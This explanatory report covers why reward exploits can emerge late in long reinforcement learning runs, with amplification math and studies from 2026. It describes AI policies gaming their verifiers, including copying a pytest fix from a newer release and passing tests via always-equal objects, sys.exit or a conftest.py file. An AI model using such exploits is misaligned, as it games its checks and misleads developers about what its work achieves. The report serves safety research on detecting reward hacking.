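# Longer reinforcement learning runs and the late emergence of reward exploits

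## What is a late-emerging exploit, and how much longer have training runs become?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program attempts a task, an automatic check scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI developers use it to produce reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before answering, or that act as agents, running commands and editing files until they finish a job. The scoring has to be automatic because a large run involves hundreds of thousands or millions of attempts. But automatic scoring has flaws, and models sometimes learn to score well without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, and they call a particular way of doing it an exploit.

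Developers often test a scoring scheme in a short, cheap pilot run before starting a full one. A late-emerging exploit stays rare or absent throughout such a pilot and spreads only with much more training. Where such exploits exist, a pilot that shows no exploits is weak evidence that the full run will be free of them.

### How the training works

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be useful assistants. Kaplan wrote it as chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

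The model being trained is called the policy. Given a task, it assigns a probability to every possible response, and running it draws one response according to those probabilities. One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout. A rollout may be a page of algebra or a long session at a command line. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from Xiaomi's language-model team, describes a run in which the average rollout was between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

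A training step begins with a batch of tasks from a fixed collection called the task pool. The policy makes several rollouts of each task, often 8 or 16. A verifier (also called a grader) scores every rollout, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make rollouts with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely. The next step starts from the adjusted model. Developers periodically save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint.

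*INTELLECT-3*, by Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, describes an openly documented model with 106 billion parameters that was trained using a different verifier for each kind of task. Programming answers had to pass up to 15 test cases. For mathematics, a simple program compared the final answer with the known one. Because that program rejected a fair number of correct answers, a second language model rechecked every answer the program had marked wrong. This could correct mistaken rejections, but it did not review wrong answers that the program had accepted, which are the kind an exploit relies on.

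"Above average" has an exact meaning in GRPO, the algorithm behind many of these runs. The comparison is with the other rollouts of the same task, and the result is the group-relative advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four rollouts of one task earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the successful rollout an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update then makes the successful rollout more probable and the other three less probable. Some teams, including Senghaas and colleagues, subtract the mean but skip the division, which here gives smaller advantages with the same signs, +0.75 and −0.25.

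If all rollouts of a task earn the same reward, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The policy therefore learns almost nothing from a task it nearly always solves, a condition known as saturation. The INTELLECT-3 and MiMo teams both filter out groups in which all rollouts pass or all fail.

The formula contains no term for how a rollout earned its reward. If the model had cheated in the example's one successful rollout, the advantage would still be +1.73. In its basic form, the algorithm also applies that number to everything the model wrote in the rollout, so a dishonest final move becomes more likely along with the honest work before it.

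### Proxy reward, gold reward and exploits

Training maximises only the verifier's score, which is called the proxy reward. The developers want something else, which is usually too laborious or too vague to compute a few thousand times an hour. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) writes r\* for the true objective and r̃ for the proxy, and calls the difference r\* − r̃ the proxy gap. Nobody observes r\* directly, so researchers use a gold reward in its place. This is a more trustworthy measure, such as hidden tests or careful human review, that they keep out of training and use only for checking.

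An exploit is a behaviour that earns proxy reward without doing the intended task. Wang and colleagues take a stricter definition of reward hacking from earlier theoretical work by Skalse and others, in which it occurs only where optimising the proxy lowers expected performance under the true reward. A model that learns to solve many more tasks honestly while cheating on a few would not meet that definition. The looser definition suits the question of timing better, because an exploit can spread through part of the task pool while overall performance is still rising.

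Exploits fall roughly into three families:

- Length. A judge model tends to score long essays above short ones, and the policy learns to pad.
- Format. The policy puts a weak answer under neat headings in a confident tone, and the judge marks it above a plainer and better one.
- Verifier. The policy gets past the check itself. In one case from *MiMo-V2.6*, the task was to repair a bug in the testing tool pytest, and the policy installed a newer release and inspected its source for the fix.

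Telling an exploit from real progress requires a gold reward, and the two are easiest to confuse when responses get longer. Senghaas and colleagues note that responses naturally grow longer over the course of reinforcement learning, and some of their harder tasks needed room for at least 64,000 tokens. Longer answers may reflect padding or more thorough reasoning, and a plot of length against training steps does not show which.

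Wang and colleagues have a finer classification, whose levels from lowest to highest are padding and formatting, fabricated reasoning, manipulation of the judge, and tampering with tests and tools. They hypothesise that policies move to higher levels as optimisation pressure grows, which implies that the higher-level exploits emerge later. Testing this would require recording when each kind of exploit first appears in a run.

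The hack rate is the share of rollouts that use an exploit, and the baseline rate is the hack rate before the run begins. Onset is the first training step at which the hack rate passes a stated threshold, so an onset means little without its threshold. If a run's hack rate is 0.1% at the start, 1% at step 150, 10% at step 240 and 50% at step 280, onset is at step 150 with a threshold of 1% and at step 280 with a threshold of 50%. A 200-step pilot would catch this exploit with the first threshold but miss it with the second.

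### Three senses of "late"

A developer who reports that a cheat turned up in the third week of a run could mean any of three things.

The policy may have sampled the exploit for the first time that week. When that first happens depends on how many rollouts the run has produced as well as on what the policy has learned. Suppose a policy uses some trick once in 100,000 rollouts on average, and training never changes that rate. A pilot with 62,000 rollouts has slightly less than an even chance of containing an example, while a run with 2.5 million rollouts should contain about 25. The trick looks like a product of long training even though the policy's behaviour has not changed.

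The exploit may instead have become common that week, after occurring rarely for a long time. This sense of "late-emerging" matters most for pilot runs, because a pilot could contain the exploit and still look clean. A few odd rollouts among tens of thousands are easy to overlook or dismiss as noise.

Or the developers may only have noticed it that week. Detection depends on who is looking and with what tools, and both usually improve during a run. Before its main run, the Xiaomi team had an agent search its training environments for ways to cheat, and the agent found many that the team had not observed in earlier training. This doesn't show whether earlier policies never used those exploits or used them unnoticed because nobody knew what to look for.

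Showing that an exploit emerged late requires applying the same detector to rollouts from the whole run, including early ones. A developer that kept its old rollouts can score them with a newer detector. Without those rollouts, an exploit that appears to have emerged late may have been present earlier but gone unchecked.

### What makes a run longer

Developers can use more compute to run more training steps, sample more rollouts per step, or make more passes over the task pool (each full pass is an epoch). They can also use it to train a bigger model or allow longer rollouts, which increases the compute per attempt but not the number of attempts.

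The published part of INTELLECT-3's full run has about five times as many steps as its pilot, but about forty times as many rollouts. The pilot, which tested a web-search environment on a model with 4 billion parameters, lasted 122 steps with 512 rollouts per step, or about 62,000 rollouts in all. The full run used 256 tasks with 16 rollouts each, or 4,096 rollouts per step. Its published curves extend to about 600 steps, which is roughly 2.5 million rollouts.

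The pilot and the full run made a similar number of passes over their task pools. The pilot drew 32 tasks per step from a pool of 2,200, for 1.8 passes in total. The full run drew about 154,000 tasks, and its pools of mathematics, code, science and logic problems held about 71,000, for a little over two passes. These figures are rough because the full run also drew on other kinds of task, and its developers removed problems that the model always solved as training went on. The hard problems therefore probably came up more often than the average suggests. Still, the pilot would be fairly representative for studying exploits that grow with repetition, but far too small for studying rare behaviours.

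Senghaas and colleagues took the pilot's success, which they showed by plotting a rising mean reward, as evidence that the environment was correct and usable. A rising reward is a reasonable check that the software works, but the plot shows the proxy reward, which would also rise if the model were learning to fool the grader.

A run's length is usually given in steps, which are a poor measure because the work and time in each step vary widely between runs. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) reconstructs a recipe known as JustRL in which one step covers 2,048 rollouts and four separate weight updates, which would be four steps under a stricter count. At the other extreme, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports coding and reasoning runs of 4,000 to 8,000 steps that took between 16 and 44 hours each. The longest averaged about 20 seconds per step,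 compared with about 1,500 seconds for INTELLECT-3.

The number of rollouts is a fair measure of progress between runs only if their developers tuned the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) to the batch size. In an experiment with GRPO, *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) doubled the batch size without changing the learning rate. The model then needed 67% more samples to reach the same performance, so doubling the batch saved only about a sixth of the steps. When the learning rate was raised in proportion to the square root of the batch size, the learning curves roughly matched again, sample for sample.

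The table compares some documented runs. One is the very short run in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), after which the developers released the model. Totals are steps multiplied by rollouts per step. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour, and the GPU-hour figure for INTELLECT-3 is an estimate based on its step time and its 480 processors.

| Run | Steps | Rollouts per step | Rollouts in total | Cost |
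|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-search pilot, Senghaas and colleagues | 122 | 512 | 62,000 | – |
| Comparison of two algorithms, Senghaas and colleagues | about 400 | – | – | – |
| Code and reasoning experiments, *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 4,000–8,000 | – | – | 600–11,000 GPU-hours per run |
| INTELLECT-3, full run, Senghaas and colleagues | about 600 | 4,096 | 2.5 million | about 120,000 GPU-hours |
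| Released model, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* | 40 | – | – | 763 GPU-hours |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro, *MiMo-V2.6* | at least 30 | 25,088 | at least 750,000 | $2.6 million |

Controlled experiments on reward hacking typically last 100 to 400 steps, about as long as the two smaller INTELLECT-3 runs. The newest production run in the table, Xiaomi's, may have had fewer steps than the pilot in the top row. Xiaomi published a timeline covering 30 steps, each with 1,568 tasks, about 25,000 rollouts and around 3 billion tokens. A smaller experiment in the same project, which compared two ways of grading, used a batch size of 128 and ran to at least step 52. The production run was larger because each step processed far more data, and it is unclear whether it had more steps.

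How this affects late exploits depends on why they emerge late. If an exploit is late only because rollouts rarely contain it, huge batches will make it appear at an early step. But if it needs many successive updates to grow from rare to common, a run of a few dozen steps may end before that happens, however many rollouts it contains.

### How fast reinforcement learning compute has grown

Reinforcement learning initially used a small share of training compute. When legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Reinforcement learning then grew very fast for a while. The best-known figure, now dated, is the tenfold increase in reasoning training between OpenAI's o1 and o3. In 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argued that if reasoning training kept growing tenfold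 every few months, it would reach the limits of total training compute, perhaps within a year, and growth would then slow to about four times a year. The philosopher Toby Ord was more pessimistic. His *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* argues that the big increases were possible only because reinforcement learning started from so little compute, and that further increases of that size would soon become impractical.

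Published numbers don't clearly show whether events followed that path. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, cautions that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales and that the method has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. If so, compute understates how much training a model now receives.

The 2026 figures from developers are partial. The most specific is Xiaomi's $2.6 million for reinforcement learning, of which 43.8% was spent on generating rollouts, 43.5% on updating the model and 12.7% on grading. The run was still small compared with the rest of the model's training. Its 30 steps, at 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens each, used roughly 100 billion tokens, while pretraining used 30 trillion. Each token takes more compute in reinforcement learning because the model has to generate it before learning from it, but not enough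 to make up for a 300-fold difference in tokens. For the Indic-first model, reinforcement learning took about 1.4% of the recorded GPU-hours.

Those models may not be representative of training at the largest American developers, which publish less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and in many cases far less. The reinforcement learning in those models must therefore also have taken less than 10^26 operations, but the statement does not show how much it took.

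Indirect evidence suggests that the later stages of training matter a great deal. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) relays data from Kaplan's post on three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. Their pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, was nearly identical, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Most of that gain presumably came after pretraining, though Anthropic did not evaluate all its models under the same settings. Kaplan also warned that limits that apply only to pretraining could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which would add risks for alignment.

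In a November 2026 talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) said that complete post-training at the frontier (everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning) is rapidly moving out of reach because of the resources it requires. Researchers outside the large companies will mostly have to study late exploits on runs with far fewer rollouts than the long runs that prompt concern about them.

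## How does training turn a rare exploit into a common one?

An exploit becomes common in two stages, either of which can last longer than a pilot run. During discovery, no rollout has used the exploit yet, so it has earned no reward. During amplification, occasional rollouts use it and score well, and each update makes it slightly more probable.

### Waiting for the first sample

If each rollout uses the exploit with probability p and a step contains N rollouts, the average step contains pN examples. When pN is well below 1, the expected wait is

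steps to first sample ≈ 1 / (pN)

An exploit that the policy uses once in a million rollouts takes, on average, about 3,900 steps to appear with 256 rollouts per step and about 122 steps with 8,192. INTELLECT-3's web-search pilot would have needed about 1,950 steps, 16 times its actual length. The full INTELLECT-3 run would have needed about 244 steps, and Xiaomi's run, which used very large batches, only about 40.

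Individual waits vary a lot around these averages. The exploit has a 63% chance of turning up within the expected time and a 5% chance of taking more than three times as long. Two runs with the same setup can therefore differ by hundreds of steps through luck alone. The formula also assumes that p stays constant until the policy first samples the exploit, but p may change as the policy learns other things.

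Most exploits work on only some tasks, which affects discovery and amplification differently. Suppose 1% of tasks have a flawed test, and the policy exploits the flaw once in 10,000 attempts at those tasks. The exploit then occurs once in a million attempts across all tasks, and that rate determines how long discovery takes. Amplification depends on the one-in-10,000 rate, because GRPO compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same task.

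Even a sampled exploit produces no learning unless its score stands out within its group. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group of G rollouts contains both passes and failures:

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G ≈ Gp when p is small

If each rollout succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of 16 rollouts succeeds is 15% at p = 1% and 0.16% at p = 0.01%. The paper is about questions that a model rarely answers correctly, but the arithmetic is the same for an exploit on a task the model can't solve honestly.

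### Amplification in a two-action model

Suppose the policy can respond to a task only with an exploit, which always earns a reward of 1, or an honest attempt, which always fails and earns 0. Let p be the probability that it uses the exploit. Training adjusts a single number, the log-odds of the exploit, z = ln(p / (1 − p)).

This toy model has an exact solution, but a real policy chooses among a vast number of responses, and changing its weights to favour one changes the others too. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the toy model's growth law for good and bad answers, and the same law holds for an exploit.

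A rare exploit grows slowly for two reasons. Few rollouts contain it, so the average update to z is proportional to p(1 − p). And when p is small, a given change in z changes p by very little, again in proportion to p(1 − p). Multiplying the two effects gives

dp/dt = η × [p(1 − p)]² × gap

Here t counts steps, η is the learning rate, and the gap is the average advantage of exploit rollouts minus that of honest ones.

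Plain policy gradient uses the raw difference in reward, which is 1 here. While the exploit's probability p is small, it grows at a rate proportional to p². The time to reach 50% scales as 1/p, so an exploit that starts out ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to get there.

GRPO in its original form divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. This is small when successes are rare, so each success counts for more. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) derives the resulting weight on a success as √((1 − p)/p), which is about 10 at p = 1% and about 100 at p = 0.01%. With this weight, growth is proportional to p^1.5, and the time to reach 50% scales as 1/√p, where p is the starting rate.

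Replicator dynamics, an equation from evolutionary biology, gives the fastest growth for rare behaviours. A type's share of the population grows in proportion to that share and to the type's advantage over the average. For the two-action model, dp/dt = η × p(1 − p), so the odds of the exploit grow by the same percentage at every step. The time the exploit takes to reach 50% therefore grows only like log(1/p₀), where p₀ is its starting probability.

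Solving the three equations from a starting rate p gives these times to 50%, in units of 1/η:

- Plain policy gradient: (1 − p)/p − p/(1 − p) + 2 ln((1 − p)/p)
- Division by the standard deviation: 2(1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p))
- Replicator dynamics: ln((1 − p)/p)

The learning rate has a different meaning in each equation, so the times below are comparable only within a row. The last column is for a run that starts at 0.01%.

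| Law | Time from 1% | Time from 0.01% | Ratio | Share of the wait spent below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 108 | 10,017 | 93 | 99% |
| Division by standard deviation | 19.7 | 200 | 10 | 90% |
| Replicator dynamics | 4.6 | 9.2 | 2 | 50% |

The middle row overstates how quickly rare exploits grow because it uses the true standard deviation, while a real run estimates it from 8 or 16 rollouts. A lone success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, however rare the exploit is, and never anything near 100. Once the exploit is too rare to appear in most groups, the wait again grows roughly in proportion to 1/p. Solving the same toy model with groups of 16 gives a ratio of about 80 between the waits for the two starting rates, much closer to 93 than to 10.

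Larger batches shorten the discovery of an exploit, but they don't shorten its amplification in the same way. If the algorithm averages over the batch, one exploit among 8,192 rollouts contributes 1/8,192 of the update. A batch 32 times larger contains, on average, 32 times as many examples of the exploit, each with 1/32 of the weight, so the average growth per step stays the same unless the developers also raise the learning rate.

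In the equations of Rad and colleagues, a response that starts with a probability of exactly zero stays there. Language models give almost any text some probability, so in practice the limit is whether training samples enough rollouts for the response to appear. Many recipes also limit amplification by penalising the policy for moving away from the starting model. Mroueh proves that GRPO with such a penalty still ends up with a higher probability of passing the verifier, honestly or not, than it started with. The final probability depends on the starting one and the strength of the penalty.

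Rad and colleagues also conclude that a faulty verifier's errors slow learning without changing the outcome, as long as it accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones. Incorrect answers then eventually disappear. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial scoring errors, and learning reversed at the predicted point. But they treat all wrong answers as equally likely to pass. An exploit is a wrong answer that passes nearly every time, so a verifier that is accurate on average can still reward it.

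### Why the curve looks flat and then sudden

Under the standard-deviation law, the learning rate can be set so that a hack rate of 0.01% at the start of training grows to 50% at step 200. The hack rate is then 0.04% at step 100. It reaches 1% at about step 180, 10% at about step 195, and 90% by step 205. Plotted on a linear scale, the curve looks flat for 180 steps and then rises steeply.

The same equation describes the exploit's growth throughout the run, including at step 190, and the exploit earns the same reward from start to finish. As the exploit becomes more common, it supplies more examples for training to reinforce, which makes it more common still. Growth slows after 50% because fewer honest rollouts remain to convert.

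The replicator law gives a less extreme version of this shape. Its hack rate would already be 1% halfway to takeoff, compared with 0.04% for the standard-deviation law and 0.02% for plain policy gradient. A logarithmic axis makes the early growth visible in all three cases if there are enough rollouts to measure it. At a rate of 0.04%, a run with 4,096 rollouts per step would produce one or two hacks per step, while a pilot with 512 would produce about one every five steps.

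### A planted exploit in a small model

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) provides measurements to set against these laws. Prime Intellect, the company that trained INTELLECT-3, planted an artificial exploit in the reward of a small model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. Each run lasted 100 steps with a batch size of 128. The reward was a weighted mix of two parts:

reward = (1 − w) × visible + w × hidden

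The visible part of the reward scored the task described in the prompt. The hidden part rewarded the response if it contained an arbitrarily chosen word, which the prompt never mentioned as a goal. The hack rate could therefore be measured by checking for the word, without judging the model's intentions.

To vary the baseline rate, the company asked for a story about an ancient forest and trained a separate model for each of six hidden words. "Whisper" started above the 50% mark, appearing in 84% of stories. The table lists the other five words with the predictions of the three toy laws, each scaled to match the 11 steps observed for "forgotten".

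| Hidden word | Baseline rate | Observed steps to 50% | Replicator | Standard deviation | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 27 | 47 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 | 51 | 150 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 26 | 62 | 220 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 29 | 88 | 430 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% at step 100 and was still rising, so its true figure is probably not much above 100.

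The plain-gradient law greatly overestimates how long the rare words would take. The replicator law fits "midnight" almost exactly, but its predicted waits for the other words are much too short. The standard-deviation law fits best of the three, though it overestimates the wait for "midnight" by half. However, INTELLECT-3's recipe did not divide by the standard deviation, so if Prime Intellect kept that setting here, the plain-gradient law should have applied. The optimiser is one plausible reason it doesn't fit. Common optimisers such as Adam, unlike the toy model, rescale each weight's update according to the recent size of its gradients, which can partly offset a weak signal.

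The published baseline rates are too imprecise to distinguish between the three laws. They are all multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the company estimated them from 640 samples. If so, "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. One appearance in 640 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%.

In the table as a whole, halving the baseline rate adds more steps when the rate is already low. Each halving adds about 3 steps between "forgotten" and "midnight", while a single halving adds more than 55 between "copper" and "Tuesday". Prime Intellect instead describes the relationship as flattening below 1%, and "ocean" and "copper" do take almost the same time. It also attributes most of the time to an early search phase, but waiting for the first sample can't account for much of the increase between "copper" and "Tuesday". If the batch of 128 counts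 rollouts, a word with a one-in-640 rate should turn up about every five steps.

Changes in other words may help explain the delay. In the "Tuesday" run, nine other words the company tracked changed in frequency by more than 5 percentage points. "Iron" rose by 20 points and "sword" by 7, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. A weekday doesn't fit easily into a fairy tale, and the policy had moved towards stories more like adventures. "Copper" caused almost no such changes, since a forest story can easily include a copper key. So two exploits with similar baseline rates may take very different amounts of retraining to become common.

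The company concludes that no exploit is too rare to be amplified, but its experiment supports this only down to a rate of about 0.16%. For much rarer exploits, the conclusion rests on theory. An exploit used once in 100,000 rollouts, for example, would have had roughly a 12% chance of appearing in an entire run of about 12,800 rollouts.

In another set of runs, the hidden word was "silver". At first the word was almost absent and the hidden reward barely varied. The word's rate then climbed from near zero to about 50% over roughly 20 steps. After that the word became nearly universal and the variation disappeared again. In every run where the exploit took hold, the within-group variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of takeoff, which the company defined as a sustained rise above 50%. At that peak, the word's rate was between 34% and 58%.

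That agreement is almost mathematically guaranteed, because the variance of a yes-or-no reward is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 50%, the same point that defines takeoff. The result confirms that the run followed the equations, but the peak comes too late to serve as a warning. The rise in variance over the preceding 20 steps would be more useful, though in a real run developers could measure it only for exploits they already knew how to detect.

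Instructions also changed the timing. Without a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the task), "silver" took off at step 64. With one that prohibited writing about metals or metallic colours, it took off at step 41. A 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, at steps 66 and 53. The company suggests that mentioning metals may have made the word more likely from the start, which would mean a higher p in the toy model. A different prompt, which permitted the model to optimise for any scoring pattern, sped up takeoff in the smaller model but prevented it within 100 steps in the larger one, so it is hard to generalise about the effect of permission. Task difficulty also shifted the timing, because of competition from the visible reward.

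### When an honest strategy is already ahead

In the two-action toy example, the honest attempt always fails. More often, a policy has some honest way to earn reward, and the exploit has to displace it. Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects what it learns, studied this case with a three-action toy example. Honest work earns an average reward of 0.8, because the model can solve 80% of the tasks. The exploit always earns 1, and failure earns 0.

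A policy that starts out equally likely to work honestly and to cheat learns to cheat. If cheating starts out much rarer, the policy first learns to work honestly, because honest work supplies far more successful examples. Once failures are mostly gone, the exploit's remaining advantage of 0.2 starts to matter, and with enough further updates the policy comes to use the exploit almost always. A pilot that stopped during the first phase would show only an improvement in honest performance.

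The change of direction can take a very long time. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026) simulates a three-action policy that starts with over 90% of its probability on the second-best action. The best action's reward is higher by Δ, and the third action's reward is zero. The experiment varied Δ from 0.5 down to 0.01 and measured how long the best action took to become more probable than the second-best. Under plain policy gradient, halving Δ more than doubled this time.

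The third, worthless action causes the extra delay. While the policy still sometimes picks it, the average reward is low enough that the second-best action counts as above average, so training reinforces that action further before the best one can catch up. An exploit that earns only slightly more reward than honest work could be delayed in the same way for a long time and still become dominant eventually.

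Geodesic proves that, of two equally rewarded actions, the one that starts out more common keeps increasing its lead, which the group calls a rich-get-richer effect. This implies that on a task the model already solves reliably, an exploit that receives the same reward as honest solutions should become less common relative to them, as long as it starts out rarer.

These results describe average updates. When Geodesic instead simulated updates from small random samples, runs from the same starting point ended differently. Even where the average calculation predicted that a run would end in honest behaviour, some runs sampled the exploit early and then learned it. A single pilot run without the exploit is weaker evidence than it looks if a repeat might learn it. Geodesic describes these toy models as aids to intuition and says they don't prove that language models behave this way.

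### Measuring what makes a trait spread

In a real run, researchers don't know the equation in advance, but they can measure how each update changes the frequency of a behaviour and ask what caused the change. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, introduces a framework for this called Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour, wrote the paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

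The framework measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the team checked it on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. A developer who knows which pressure is spreading a misaligned trait might be able to remove that pressure instead of training against the trait itself. Measuring these pressures would also help settle arguments about why traits spread, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

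A closely related method appeared a month earlier. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the Price equation, which biologists use to track traits under natural selection, also holds for reinforcement learning. For a trait that an observer can read directly from a response, the equation is

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is the trait score of a response, and ω is the factor by which the update multiplied that response's probability. If s is 1 for a rollout that uses an exploit and 0 otherwise, the average s is the hack rate, and the equation reduces to the new hack rate being the old one multiplied by the average ω of the exploit rollouts. If an update makes those rollouts 5% more probable on average, a hack rate of 0.1% becomes 0.105%, a change too small to notice. At a hack rate of 40%, the same 5% would add two percentage points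 in one step.

The equation also applies to behaviour that only tends to accompany success. Soubki and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic, where each prompt included a hint suggesting an answer. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. After 100 updates, models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test, while models whose hints had been right 10% or 25% of the time did not. With four options, copying a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing.

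In each condition, the equation's running total came within 0.033 of the directly measured change, on a scale where 1 would mean that changing the hint always changed the answer. The method can explain growth that has already happened, but it can't predict when an exploit will start to spread quickly, because calculating ω requires the model from after the update as well as the one from before. It also requires a way to score the trait and enough sampled responses that show it. If an exploit appears in one in a million responses, a few hundred samples would almost certainly contain no examples.

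So far p has been the rate of one particular trick, but a long run covers many kinds of task, and a more general habit could spread across them. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a mathematical toy model, considers one such habit, reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about how to obtain reward and acts on its conclusions. In the toy model, each rollout either contains this reasoning or doesn't. Reward-seeking becomes more common where it scores better than working without such reasoning, much as in replicator dynamics, and the model also gets better at each approach the more it uses it.

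With a single training environment, reward-seeking can become dominant if it scores better from the start and the task-specific approach doesn't improve too quickly. It can also become dominant if it starts with an equal score and improves fast enough. Adding environments favors reward-seeking when skill at it transfers between environments better than task-specific skill does. In the simulations, even a rarer initial tendency could dominate if training was diverse enough, and the boundary between the two outcomes was close to a straight line on a log-log plot. A low baseline rate in one environment may therefore be weak evidence that reward-seeking will stay rare in a run that covers thousands.

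That conclusion depends heavily on how well each kind of skill transfers, which the toy model assumes and doesn't measure. The toy model also assumes that learning one approach doesn't help with learning the other, which the essay calls probably unrealistic. One reader objected that it should account for how hard skills are to acquire, since reasoning about the grader may add little when the AI must do most of the task anyway. The toy model runs until learning is complete, so it predicts which approach wins but not how many steps that takes. The essay proposes testing it by fine-tuning small language models to raise their starting rate of reward-seeking, measuring how well reward-seeking transfers, and then varying the number of environments.

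## Which exploits must wait for the model to learn another skill?

Some exploits are absent early in a run because the policy can't yet carry them out. To take its bug fix from a newer release of pytest, Xiaomi's policy had to pick a suitable release, install it, find the right file and understand the code. These steps are also useful in honest programming, so training can reward them long before the policy combines them to cheat.

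Suppose an exploit takes five steps like these, and the policy has a 5% chance of taking the required action at each one. If the steps are independent, the full sequence occurs once in 3.2 million rollouts, and a pilot of 62,000 rollouts has about a 2% chance of containing it. If training on honest tasks then raises the chance at each step to 50%, the sequence occurs once in 32 rollouts. A run with 4,096 rollouts per training step would then produce about 128 examples in one training step, even though training had never rewarded the exploit before.

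*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes the same argument about honest reasoning. A starting model may be able to do each step of a problem yet almost never get them all right in one attempt, so making each step more reliable can produce what looks like a sudden new capability. The probabilities multiply in the same way when the steps lead to an exploit.

Larger batches help a policy find an exploit earlier in training if the exploit is rare but already within its abilities. They help much less if the exploit depends on a skill the policy has not learned, because learning the skill takes updates. A pilot run with huge batches and few steps could therefore miss a skill-dependent exploit even if it catches a rare one.

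The honest tasks also have to reward partial progress. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) studies programming problems on which no rollout passed every test, so GRPO had nothing to learn from. The researchers first rewarded the share of tests passed. The rate of full passes stayed below 1% during this warm-up, but after they switched to rewarding only full passes, the model abruptly found the key strategy and learned to solve the problems reliably. Partial credit could presumably prepare a model for an exploit in the same way.

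### Recognising an exploit before using it

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for this kind of preparation during a coding run. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open programming model, on 3,200 competition problems from a collection called CodeContests. The policy saw only the problem statement. Its reward was the share of tests it passed in an incomplete pytest suite, which had three weaknesses:

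- A solution could return an object that claims to equal anything, so every comparison with the expected answer succeeds.
- It could call sys.exit, which ends the program before a failing test counts.
- It could supply a configuration file, conftest.py, that changes how pytest reports results.

A complete test suite provided the gold reward. A rollout counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the proxy and below 0.1 on the gold reward.

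At each checkpoint the team also gave the model a fixed set of problems with ready-made solutions, some honest, some hacked and some wrong. The team asked the model whether each solution did the task, whether a limited test suite would accept it, and whether a specific mechanism would let it pass without doing the task. These questions test what Beigi and colleagues call correctness self-assessment, proxy recognition and exploit reasoning, in that order. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5.

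They looked for the same abilities in the model's internal activations. For each ability, they averaged the activations for high-scoring answers, subtracted the average for low-scoring answers, and measured how strongly each checkpoint's activations pointed in the resulting direction.

| Measure | Onset from the model's answers | Onset from its activations |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness self-assessment | step 27 | step 22 |
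| Proxy recognition | step 47 | step 43 |
| Exploit reasoning | step 103 | step 96 |
| Sustained hacking | step 164 | – |

The threshold for the answers was 0.25. For sustained hacking it was a hack rate of at least 25% at two consecutive evaluations.

The proxy pass rate climbed to 0.86 over the run. The gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while the hack rate levelled off near 65%. A pilot that stopped at step 100 would have ended with the gold pass rate around its peak, before the hack rate began its main rise.

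The gap of about 60 steps between exploit reasoning and hacking depends partly on how hacking is defined. The gold pass rate was already falling during those steps, and a growing number of solutions passed the proxy tests but only some of the gold tests. The team labels these solutions "narrow-honest" and doesn't count them as hacks. Counting them would put the onset of hacking earlier.

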